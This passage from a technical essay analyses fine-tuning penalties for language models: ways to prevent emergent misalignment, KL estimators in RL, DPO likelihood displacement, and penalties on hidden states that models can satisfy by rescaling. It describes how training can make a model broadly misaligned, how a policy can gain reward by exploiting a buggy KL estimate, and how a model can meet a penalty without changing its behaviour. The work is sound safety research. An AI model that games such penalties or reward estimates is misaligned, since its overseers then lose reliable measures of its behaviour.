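| What it restricts | Changes in 20 features, in one direction | Up to four directions per layer, set to zero |
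| Misaligned after two epochs | About 32% (λ = 3,000) | 0.024% |
| Narrow bad behaviour after one epoch | Mostly kept | Lost |

Two epochs may not be the same amount of training in both cases, because the number and size of the updates also depend on the data set, the batch size and the learning rate. Nadaf's longest run was two epochs, so how well the projection works under longer training is unknown. The projection covers more layers, but it leaves more than 5,000 directions free in each, and the 18 layers after layer 30 can write along the removed directions again.

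The most important difference is in the last row. A model that doesn't learn to give bad financial advice has little to generalise from, so it isn't surprising that it stays aligned elsewhere. Nadaf had required the narrow behaviour to stay within 5 points of its original level, and reports that the projection failed to do this. The two measures also aren't independent, because both come from the same alignment score. Nadaf therefore leaves open whether the projection removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to take on a bad character at all.

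Removing the projection before the test can also hide harmful behaviour that the model learned outside the subspace. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer depends on p + q, where p lies inside the subspace and q outside it. The original model has p = −2 and q = 0, and fitting the training data requires a total of 1. With p set to zero during training, the model can fit the data by raising q to 1. When p returns to −2 for the test, the total is −1 and the answers look careful. Testing the model with the projection still in place would show whether this happened.

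A related experiment suggests that optimisers compensate for changes to the hidden state. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, pushed hidden states away from a misalignment direction while fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice. Broad misalignment rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent, a result they replicated over three training seeds. Random pushes caused no rise. Nadaf, following their account, explains that the optimiser compensated for the constant push by strengthening the misalignment direction more than it otherwise would have. The one-sided feature penalty avoids this problem because it stops pushing once a feature returns to its original level.

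Other results from Nadaf's study suggest that misalignment can arise through more than one mechanism. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of an already misaligned model, misalignment fell only from 27.9 to 17.7 per cent. Either the remaining misalignment comes from another mechanism, or the projection is less effective when applied after training.

A hard constraint on the weights had almost no effect on misalignment. Nadaf removed the part of each gradient that would have let the trained matrices write along the subspace, and 26.6 per cent of answers were still misaligned, against 26.7 per cent without the constraint. The model also kept its narrow behaviour. The constraint probably failed because the original weights can still write along those directions when their inputs change.

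Runs in which the model still learns the narrow task are a fairer comparison with the feature penalty. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt projected out one direction while training with LoRA on insecure code, and misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent while the model kept its coding skill. Projecting out a random direction left misalignment at 4.4 per cent. In earlier work, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) projected out several directions they had first interpreted, and reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter model, though some misalignment remained with both methods.

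Nadaf's 0.0 per cent is therefore good evidence that removing this subspace stops that model from learning to be a bad adviser, but weak evidence that a hard constraint prevents rerouting. To test the second claim, researchers would need to apply the penalty and the projection to the same directions in the same model, check that both versions learn the narrow task equally well, and then keep training.

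## Sampled KL penalties and preference margins

The KL divergence between a fine-tuned model's outputs and the original model's is an invariant penalty. In reinforcement learning, however, developers usually estimate it from sampled tokens instead of full next-token distributions, and this estimate can fail even though the divergence itself is sound.

In this kind of training, a language model writes answers, a reward function R scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, π, and the usual goal is to maximise

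E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the reference π_ref is typically the model before this training. For whole answers, the exact KL is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too long to compute. Most implementations therefore compare the probabilities that the two models give to the tokens generated during training, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert.

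### Three estimators

The standard formulas come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a token y that the policy has sampled, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log r,

k2 = ½(log r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is close to the KL divergence only when the two distributions are similar. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This leaves the average unchanged because r averages 1 over the policy's samples, and it keeps k3 from being negative because log r is never larger than r − 1.

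Schulman compared the three estimators on two normal distributions with variance 1. When the means were 0.1 apart, the true KL was 0.005, and the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times that value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the means were 1 apart, k2 was 25 per cent too high on average. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better. This conclusion applies to measuring the KL, but training also needs the gradient, for which the ranking is different.

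### The gradient of each estimator

Developers can either subtract one of these estimates, k, from the reward as a fixed number, which makes the penalty's gradient k·∇log π(y), or put it in the loss and differentiate it, which gives ∇k. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains that the true gradient is the sum of the two, because the policy determines both k for each token and how often that token appears.

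Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The KL is 0.9·ln 1.8 + 0.1·ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Let u be the first token's logit minus the second's. The derivative of the KL with respect to u is 0.9 × 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.20. It is positive, so a correct penalty lowers u and pulls the policy towards the reference.

| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average | Gradient if used in the reward | Gradient if used in the loss |
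|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the KL estimate is correct on average, but the penalty only adds noise to the gradient and doesn't reduce the KL. This is because probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the gradient of log π(y) average zero.

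k3 in the reward pushes the wrong way in this example. It charges 2.39 for the rare token and 0.14 for the common one, so training makes the rare token rarer, which raises its charge further.

k3 in the loss pulls towards the reference, but its average gradient belongs to a different divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), with the arguments exchanged. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses this version. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that such choices follow principles for estimating a number and overlook the term's job as a loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that reports k3's value but uses k2's gradient.

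Exchanging the arguments of the KL can change the optimal policy a great deal. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β = 0.1. With the intended KL, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.005 per cent. With the arguments exchanged, that probability is 4.8 per cent, according to Tang and Munos's formula for the optimum. In their simulations with 100 possible answers, training with k3 in the loss converged to the optimum for the exchanged arguments.

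### Results in language models

The difference matters less while the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, and using k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters. These two models start far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL between them, while using k3 in the loss made little progress.

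Even a correct gradient for each token's KL term omits that token's effect on later KL terms, because the choice of one token affects which tokens follow. Counting the KL of all later tokens toward each token's gradient restores the missing part, and in the same experiment this reduced the KL faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable for Llama at every value of β but one. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value, for both models. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance. The two-token example suggests more specifically that the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

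The other two settings were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain in accuracy for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the sciences. These scores measure ability, not closeness to the reference. Lower values of β also gave higher scores, and the same β need not pull equally hard in both settings (0.20 against 0.40 in the table), so part of the gain could come from a weaker pull rather than a more accurate one.

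### Samples from an older policy

Large training runs often use answers from an earlier version of the policy, which biases all of these estimates. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a 2025 report on an open model, corrects k3 by multiplying it by the importance ratio w = π(y)/π_old(y), which gives more weight to tokens that the current policy produces more often than the old one did. With this weighting, the average of w·k3 over the old samples is the current KL.

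The gradient becomes correct as well, because w also depends on π. Since ∇w = w∇log π and ∇k3 = (1 − r)∇log π,

∇(w·k3) = w·(k3 + 1 − r)·∇log π = w·log(π/π_ref)·∇log π.

The correction cancels the ratio r, leaving a logarithm as the multiplier on ∇log π. This helps most when the policy gives a token far less probability than the reference does, the case that *DeepSeek-V3.2* singles out. If the policy gives a token probability 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, the multiplier is −499 with uncorrected k3 in the loss and −6.2 with the correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the correction helps training converge stably.

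This makes the gradient correct for each token, but not for whole answers. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer, and Shah and colleagues note that such products vary enormously for long answers. They therefore compared the uncorrected options by training Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game with answers from policies several updates old. Training was unstable without a KL term, but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

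The exponential growth of k3 is a bigger problem for diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer instead of writing it token by token. The 2025 paper *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* applies the KL estimator to entire answers. If log r = 10 for an answer, k3 is about 22,000 and k2 is 50. The paper uses k2 for this reason, and reports that this choice was crucial for stable learning on Sudoku puzzles.

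### How the reading becomes negative

Unlike an old policy, which can usually still produce any token, a sampler can be set to exclude some tokens. Suppose the first token in the example ends the answer, and the developer has set a minimum length. Until the answer is long enough, the sampler blocks that token and always returns the second one. k1 is then ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 every time, although the true KL is still 0.37. Subtracting this negative penalty increases the reward, and the increase grows as the policy makes the forced token less likely.

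| Policy's probability for the forced token | k1 reading | True KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | −3.91 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | −6.21 | 0.69 |

The measured KL has no lower limit, even though the true KL can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Unlike the rescaled two-weight unit, the policy changes its outputs, and the penalty rewards it for moving away from the reference.

How training would exploit this depends on whether k1 is in the loss or the reward. With k1 in the loss, gradient descent lowers the probability of every token the sampler returns. Normally these updates cancel out on average, but they can't when the sampler can return only one token. With k1 in the reward, the bonus by itself makes the forced token more likely, which moves the policy toward the reference. But earlier tokens also get credit for the bonus, so the policy can learn to reach points where it would stop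 but the reference would continue. Fifteen forced tokens at −1.61 each, with β = 0.2, add 4.8 to the reward, which could easily outweigh the reward for a good answer.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its reinforcement-learning library TRL warns about minimum lengths for this reason, and also about top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens. If the policy's top tokens hold 60 per cent of its probability, and the reference gives the same tokens 90 per cent, split in the same proportions, every sampled token gives a reading of ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. Hugging Face writes that exploiting such a bug can often be much easier than learning the real task. It recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length, and ideally keeping the KL between 0 and 10.

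### A reported failure

*Unstable PPO training*, a Hugging Face forum post, describes using PPO to train a small Gemma model to answer questions from a given text. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning method that usually puts the KL estimate in the reward. TRL displayed a warning about a KL of −5,529.82, and the run then failed with invalid numbers. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure.

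A true KL can't be negative, so the estimate was wrong, but the cause isn't clear from the post. TRL had also reported an average ratio of more than two quadrillion for a batch, against a threshold of 10. A ratio that large could mean the run had already broken down numerically, in which case the negative KL would be a symptom and not something the policy had learned to exploit. One fix the user tried was setting a minimum length, which Hugging Face advises against.

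A negative reading can also weaken the KL penalty. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course describes how early work on fine-tuning language models from human feedback adjusted β automatically to keep the KL near a target. The adjustment formula lowers β at its maximum rate when the reading is negative. A lower β shrinks the false bonus, but it also loosens the real constraint on the policy. The lecture describes current practice as a small fixed β, or no KL term in many recipes for reasoning models.

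### Estimates that can't reward the drift

k2 and k3 are never negative, so they can't pay a bonus. In the loss, both pull the forced token back towards the reference. Their size is still wrong. k3 is 2.39 for the forced token, more than six times the true KL, and its gradient is 3.6 instead of 0.20. The documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* states the condition that fails here. The estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the developer supplies, and for other tokens it stays non-negative but estimates neither direction of the KL. Importance ratios can't fully repair this, since no weight restores a token that never appears.

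Summing over the vocabulary at each position is safer, and gives 0.37 in the example whichever token the sampler returns. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes an estimator based on Rao–Blackwellisation, a general technique that replaces a sampled value with its average over the possible outcomes. The sampler still determines which positions contribute, but it can no longer make a position's contribution negative.

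Summing over a large vocabulary takes memory and time. *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a truncated sum instead. Any truncated sum has to account for the tokens it omits, or it can come out negative. If the policy gives its top token 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.8, that token contributes 0.4·ln 0.5, or −0.28. Treating all the other tokens as one adds 0.6·ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.66, which makes the total positive.

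### What direct preference optimisation measures

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the sampling and the separate reward function. It starts from the best policy for the KL-regularised objective above, which is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. The unknown Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises

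−log σ(β·m), with m = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Adding the same amount to both log-probabilities can change the model's behaviour but leaves m unchanged, which is the opposite of a measurement freedom. The table shows three possible results of training on one pair, with β = 0.1 and the original model as the reference.

| | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Difference | DPO loss |
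|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −10 | −12 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −15 | −25 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −10 | −20 | 10 | 0.37 |
| The preferred answer rises | −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.37 |

In the second row, the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely (e⁵ ≈ 148), yet the loss is as low as in the last row, where it has become 150 times more likely.

Both answers can become less likely only because the model can write many others, which must gain the probability these two lose. The fall may be harmless. The preferred answer started with a probability of only 0.005 per cent, and in an answer of 50 tokens, a drop of 5 in log-probability makes each token about 10 per cent less likely on average. The effect on behaviour depends on which answers become more likely.

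### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred answer's probability. They show that it can be catastrophic, because probability can shift from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning. When they trained a language model to refuse unsafe prompts, the displacement could make it less safe. They trace these failures to pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers are similar.

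A model with three possible answers shows how similarity can cause this. Each answer's score is the inner product of its fixed vector with a hidden state h, and training changes only h. Two differently worded refusals have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, 0), and a harmful answer has (0, 3). At h = (1, 0) the scores are 2, 2 and 0, so each refusal has a probability of 47 per cent and the harmful answer has a probability of 6 per cent.

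Suppose the developer prefers the first refusal to the second. The gradient of m with respect to h is the difference between their vectors, (0, 1). The component that makes both answers refusals cancels, so training moves h only along (0, 1), which raises the harmful answer's score three times as fast as the preferred refusal's. At h = (1, 3), the scores are 5, 2 and 9. The preferred refusal is now 20 times as likely as the rejected one, which is what the loss is designed to achieve, but its probability is 1.8 per cent and the harmful answer's is 98 per cent.

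If the harmful answer were the rejected one, the difference would be (2, −2), and training would lower the harmful answer's score. Razin and colleagues draw the same practical lesson, that developers should choose pairs with sufficiently distinct preferences. Their CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity) measures how similar the two answers' hidden states are and identifies the pairs that contribute most to displacement. In their experiments, removing pairs with high length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of safety. The filter doesn't change the loss function, though, so displacement can still occur on the remaining pairs.

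### Adding an absolute term

A more direct repair is to make the loss depend on the preferred answer's own probability, by adding

−α·log π(y_w).

With α = 0.1, this adds 1.5 to the loss when both answers fall, 1.0 when only the rejected one falls and 0.5 when the preferred one rises. The three results no longer tie, and the loss now favours the last. A milder version charges only for a fall below the reference:

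α·max(0, log π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_w)).

It adds 0.5 when both answers fall and nothing in the other two cases.

In the three-answer model, the absolute term also restores the direction that the margin cancelled. At h = (1, 3), the gradient of the preferred refusal's log-probability is about (1.96, −1.96), so the term raises the first coordinate, which both refusals share, and lowers the second, which favours the harmful answer. How far h moves depends on α and how much the margin still pushes the other way.

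The term protects much less when there are many possible answers. Holding the preferred answer's log-probability at −10 fixes only 0.005 per cent of the probability and leaves the rest free to move among answers that are not in the data. The developer has to rely on the model treating similar answers alike. A KL penalty on the model's own answers would cover more answers, but estimating it requires the sampling that DPO avoids.

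## How to design a penalty that resists these changes

Developers can find many of these weaknesses before training starts by listing the changes to the model that would alter the penalty's measurement but not the behaviour. For example, the input to a normalisation layer can be rescaled, one of two matrices that act only through their product can be scaled up if the other is scaled down, and a layer with added constants can cancel a shift in its input. The list also depends on which weights are trainable, because rotating the hidden states preserves the behaviour only if later layers can learn to reverse the rotation.

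The developer next computes the effective penalty for each change. For rescaling by a factor c, they write the reading as a function of c and find its lowest value. This shows whether the penalty is void like a², altered like a² + b², or invariant like a²b². The developer can then choose a remedy, and should repeat the calculation for the repaired penalty.

An experiment by Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, illustrates the problem. Someone who obtains a model's stored hidden states may be able to work out the prompts, so Bell fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to make the hidden states of different prompts harder to tell apart. The basic penalty was

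λ·max(0, m − τ)²,

where τ is a threshold and m is roughly the distance from one prompt's hidden state to the closest of eight others. Bell measured m outside the 128 directions to which the model's loss is most sensitive. A KL anchor held the outputs near the original model's.

Dividing every hidden state by a constant divides m by the same constant, and a large enough constant brings m below τ. The model can therefore meet the penalty without changing its behaviour wherever the rest of the model can cancel the rescaling. The KL anchor doesn't prevent this. The table shows the result for this penalty and three variants at the highest penalty weight, λ = 0.001. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text.

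| Added to the training loss | Distance in all directions | Distance outside the 128, as a fraction of that | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 146.6 | 0.87 | 1,330 |
| Distance penalty | 121.3 | 0.86 | 1,361 |
| Distance penalty, with a reward for distance inside the 128 | 407.3 | 0.27 | 4,716 |
| Penalty on the ratio of outside to inside distance | 149.1 | 0.88 | 1,343 |
| Distance penalty, with a hidden-state anchor | 65.2 | 0.88 | 1,344 |

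With the basic penalty, distances fell by 17 per cent inside the 128 directions and 19 per cent outside them, while perplexity rose by 2 per cent. Because the two falls are nearly equal, the most likely explanation is that the model rescaled its hidden states, though Bell didn't reverse the rescaling to check. Someone who first rescaled the stored hidden states to a standard size would probably find the prompts about as easy to tell apart as before. All the models predicted text far worse than GPT-2 Small normally does, even without a penalty, so the numbers may not hold for a model that performs normally.

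Bell also attributes the third row to a symmetry in which the output weights cancel a stretch of the 128 directions. The cancellation can't be exact, because a normalisation layer divides each hidden state by a length that depends on how much of it lies in the stretched directions. Perplexity more than tripled, so the behaviour changed too. The simpler explanation is that the loss rewarded larger distances with no upper limit.

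### Which changes to ignore

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a measure comparing the hidden states of two networks should not ignore every change that later layers could cancel. Let X and Y be matrices of the two networks' hidden states, each with one row for each of n examples and one column for each of p dimensions. Multiplying X by an invertible matrix A leaves the first network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights absorb the inverse of A. But if p is at least n, and X and Y both have rank n, some invertible A turns X into Y. A measure that ignores all invertible maps then cannot distinguish X from Y, however different they are. REPINA with linear maps has the same weakness on small batches.

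Kornblith and colleagues also point out that training depends on scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks that start from different random weights develop similar large components. They therefore recommend a measure that ignores rotations and overall rescaling, but not a separate stretch along each axis. A measure that ignored those stretches as well would ignore every invertible linear map, because every invertible matrix is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations).

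CKA, the measure they propose, has the invariances they recommend. After subtracting each column's mean, its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖),

which equals 1 when Y is a rotated or rescaled copy of X. *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making models forget what they have learned, uses CKA for this reason, since training noise and normalisation can change the overall size of hidden states.

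These invariances suit comparisons between separately trained networks, because each network's later layers fit its own hidden states. They work less well in a fine-tuning penalty, because rotating the hidden states while the later layers are frozen usually changes the output but leaves CKA at 1.

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider moving some of the hidden states a distance c in one direction. If the next layer's weights ignore that direction, its output stays the same. They prove that as c grows, the CKA between the old and new hidden states approaches

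ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m_S‖²/E‖x‖² · √D,

where ρ is the share of hidden states that stay in place, m_S is their mean, E‖x‖² is the average squared length and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the data vary.

If four hidden states are (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), moving the first to (1, 0, 10) lowers CKA from 1 to 0.50, and moving it further can lower CKA to 0.47. With 10,000 hidden states and an effective dimension of 100, moving one state of average length far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001.

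The opposite failure, in which behaviour changes but CKA barely does, is more dangerous for a penalty. Suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and later layers use only the smaller one to decide whether to refuse a request. Setting that coordinate to zero on every input destroys the refusals but lowers CKA by only 0.00005. Davari and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing low-variance directions hardly changed CKA but made probes much less accurate. They also optimised CKA directly and could raise or lower it with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

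Other measures have not solved this problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports tests in which no measure consistently did best. Stitching checks function more directly. It connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small fitted map and tests whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that even a version of CKA that accounts for a model's own invariances can differ considerably from similarity measured by stitching.

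A developer designing a penalty should ignore a change only if the trainable weights can cancel it on every input that matters, and whether they can depends on the model.

### An invariant quantity

If the only harmless change is overall rescaling, dividing by length removes it. To discourage hidden states from pointing along an unwanted direction v, a developer can penalise

cos²(h, v) = (h·v)² / (‖h‖²·‖v‖²).

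Multiplying h by any non-zero constant leaves this unchanged. Adaptive sharpness and the sparsity penalty with decoder lengths rely on the same kind of cancellation.

A ratio can still fall because its denominator grows. Suppose the reading is the squared component of h along v, divided by the squared length of h. If v is the first axis and h = (3, 4, 0), the reading is 9/25, or 0.36. Adding 12 to the third coordinate lowers it to 9/169, or 0.05. If the next layer normalises its input and ignores the third coordinate, multiplying its other weights by 13/5 restores the old output exactly. The same factor works for every hidden state of length 5 whose third coordinate changes from 0 to 12.

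The price of a cosine penalty is a gradient that shrinks as activations grow. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied this in networks that learn to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. For two vectors at an angle φ, the gradient of the cosine with respect to one of them, z, has length

sin φ/‖z‖.

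As with weights before a normalisation layer, a longer vector gets a smaller gradient and also turns less for an update of a given size. If both vectors have length ρ and the angle between them is φ, one step with learning rate γ changes their cosine by less than 2γ·sin²φ/ρ², so vectors ten times as long need about a hundred times as many steps. Each step also makes z longer, although in a real network the vectors share weights, and Draganov and colleagues saw some vectors shrink even without weight decay.

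Their remedies worked to varying degrees. Dividing all initial weights by 8 raised the accuracy of one method, SimSiam, on a set of images from 40.5 to 50.2 per cent after 100 epochs. For another, SimCLR, dividing by 2 raised accuracy on a different set from 40.5 to 42.8 per cent, but dividing by 8 lowered it to 36.8. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so this option is rarely available. Multiplying each vector's gradient by ‖z‖ is more practical and improved SimCLR on small images, but training failed to converge on larger ones and with methods like SimSiam. The multiplication also removes only one of the two factors of length.

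Developers already use cosine terms on language models. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning and rewarded correct solutions for having similar hidden states just before the answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 52.0 to 58.2 per cent. The gradient of their term has the same factor of 1/‖h‖, so a weight on the term that suits one model may not suit another. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a twentyfold difference in average hidden-state length between families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adam doesn't remove this dependence, because it rescales the combined gradient without changing the cosine term's share of it.

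Bell's ratio penalty shows that an invariant term can easily have no effect. The ratio of outside to inside distance started at 2.0, the target was 1.5, and training ended at 2.0. Bell estimates the penalty's gradient with respect to the ratio as 2λ·(2.0 − 1.5), which is 0.001 at the highest weight and far below the gradient of the main loss. The gradient with respect to the outside distance is even smaller, about 0.000016, because the derivative of the ratio is divided by the inside distance of about 64.

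### Why normalising is not always enough

The cosine between two vectors ignores their lengths, but it changes when all vectors stretch along one axis and shrink along another. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that training does not determine this stretch in some models. The paper studies recommender systems that give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two.

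Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the items' first coordinates by 3 and their second by 1/3, and divide the user's coordinates by the same numbers, the items become (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3) and the user becomes (2/3, 3). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98. Multiplying the items' first coordinates by 1/3 and their second by 3 instead would make it −0.98.

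Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the regulariser. In their model, X holds the data, the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. One common penalty acts on the product,

λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

and another acts on the two sets of vectors separately,

λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

Stretching a dimension of A and shrinking the same dimension of B by the same factor leaves ABᵀ unchanged. A penalty on the product therefore has the same value for every stretch, and the cosines are arbitrary. A penalty on the user and item embeddings separately is lowest when their scales are balanced. This leaves only rotations free, and they don't change cosines.

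The invariant penalty therefore leaves the cosines undetermined. Training can't lower this penalty by rescaling, but the penalty also doesn't fix the scale for a second measurement. A developer who added a penalty on item cosines to this model would also need the separate penalty or some other way to fix the stretch.

Some permitted stretches give absurd results. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted stretch makes the cosine between every two different items zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that the item similarities varied greatly with the stretch. They chose the stretches themselves, so this shows that the cosines are arbitrary, but not that an optimiser would exploit that arbitrariness. They also don't claim that the unique cosines under the separate penalty are the most meaningful ones.

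### A constraint kept during training

Steck and colleagues suggest training on the cosine itself as one solution. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a reply from February 2026, develops this into a general rule that normalisation belongs inside training. Normalising afterwards doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed the vectors' directions. Bouhsine instead requires every item vector b_j to satisfy

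‖b_j‖ = 1

throughout training, for example by dividing it by its length after each step.

The advice is sensible, but the proof behind it has a gap. Bouhsine claims that no stretch, apart from leaving everything as it is, can keep all item vectors at length 1. If a stretch multiplies coordinate i by s_i, keeping b at length 1 requires

Σ (s_i² − 1)·b_i² = 0.

b_i can be nonzero where s_i differs from 1, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Bouhsine overlooks this and concludes that b_i must be zero there. For example, the vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both keep length 1 when their first coordinates are multiplied by s and their second by t, with s² + t² = 2. Their cosine, however, changes from 0 to (s² − t²)/2, which is 0.96 when s = 1.4 and t = 0.2. Dividing the user vectors' coordinates by the same s and t keeps every prediction the same.

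Adding the item (1, 0) would rule this out, because its length stays at 1 only if s = 1. More generally, the claim holds when the table of squared item coordinates has full column rank, which requires at least as many items as dimensions. A large catalogue will usually meet that condition.

If the loss depends only on the product ABᵀ, the embeddings can change in more ways than stretching along the axes, because any invertible matrix can act on the items while its inverse acts on the users. Requiring unit item lengths rules out all of these matrices except rotations only if there are at least k(k + 1)/2 sufficiently varied items in k dimensions, which is 1,275 items for 50 dimensions. The simulation by Steck and colleagues had 50 dimensions and 1,000 items, so unit item lengths alone would have left some freedom to change the cosines.

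Bouhsine's case is stronger for models such as CLIP that compute their loss from cosines, the quantity the developer wants to measure. Changing those cosines generally changes the loss, so the loss works together with the constraint.

Fixing vectors at unit length prevents the model from using length. A recommender, for example, can no longer give a popular item a longer vector. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains that normalisation limits what a model can learn from magnitude. Draganov and colleagues found that their networks gave shorter vectors to unfamiliar images, so length can carry useful information. A constraint also covers only the part of the model it applies to, so it doesn't prevent rerouting through other parts.

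### An anchor on scale

Instead of forbidding a change in scale, a developer can make it expensive. Let M be the average of hhᵀ over a set of inputs, and M₀ the same average for the original model. The added term is

κ‖M − M₀‖²,

where κ is its weight. Bell proposes fixing this second moment as a way to block rescaling, but did not test it.

This anchor penalises both overall rescaling and stretches along an axis. It still allows any map T for which TM₀Tᵀ = M₀, which includes every rotation when M₀ is the identity matrix. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, M₀ has nearly 17 million entries per layer, and small batches give a poor estimate of M. Anchoring only the average squared length takes less memory and compute, but it permits more changes.

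Averages can also hide changes to rare inputs. Suppose all hidden states have a squared length of 100, and 1 per cent of them belong to harmful answers. Training could make the harmful-answer states ten times shorter, which reduces their squared length to 1, and raise the squared length of the rest to 101. The average would still be 100. If the next layer normalises its input, neither change affects that layer's output, but an unnormalised penalty on harmful answers falls by a factor of 100. Computing the anchor separately on the inputs that the penalty measures would prevent this.

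The weight κ matters as much as the formula. In the two-weight unit with ab = 4, the penalty 0.5·a² is 8 when b = 1. If we add κ(b − 1)², rescaling can lower the total only to 5.6 when κ = 10, but to 1.3 when κ = 0.1.

Bell added an anchor on the squared distance from the original hidden states and attributes its failure to its small weight, 0.00001. But a term too weak to matter should not have changed the result, and distances between prompts fell to 44 per cent of their unpenalised value with the anchor, against 83 per cent with the distance penalty alone. The anchor may have favoured shorter hidden states. If h has the same length as the original state but has turned away from it by an angle θ, multiplying h by cos θ, which is less than 1, brings it as close as possible to the original. Recording θ would test this explanation.

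### A penalty on outputs

Where the unwanted behaviour appears in the model's answers, the developer can penalise the answers directly, with

λ·E[s(y)],

where y is the model's answer to a prompt and s is a score for the unwanted behaviour. Like a KL penalty against a reference model, this term ignores internal changes that leave the outputs the same.

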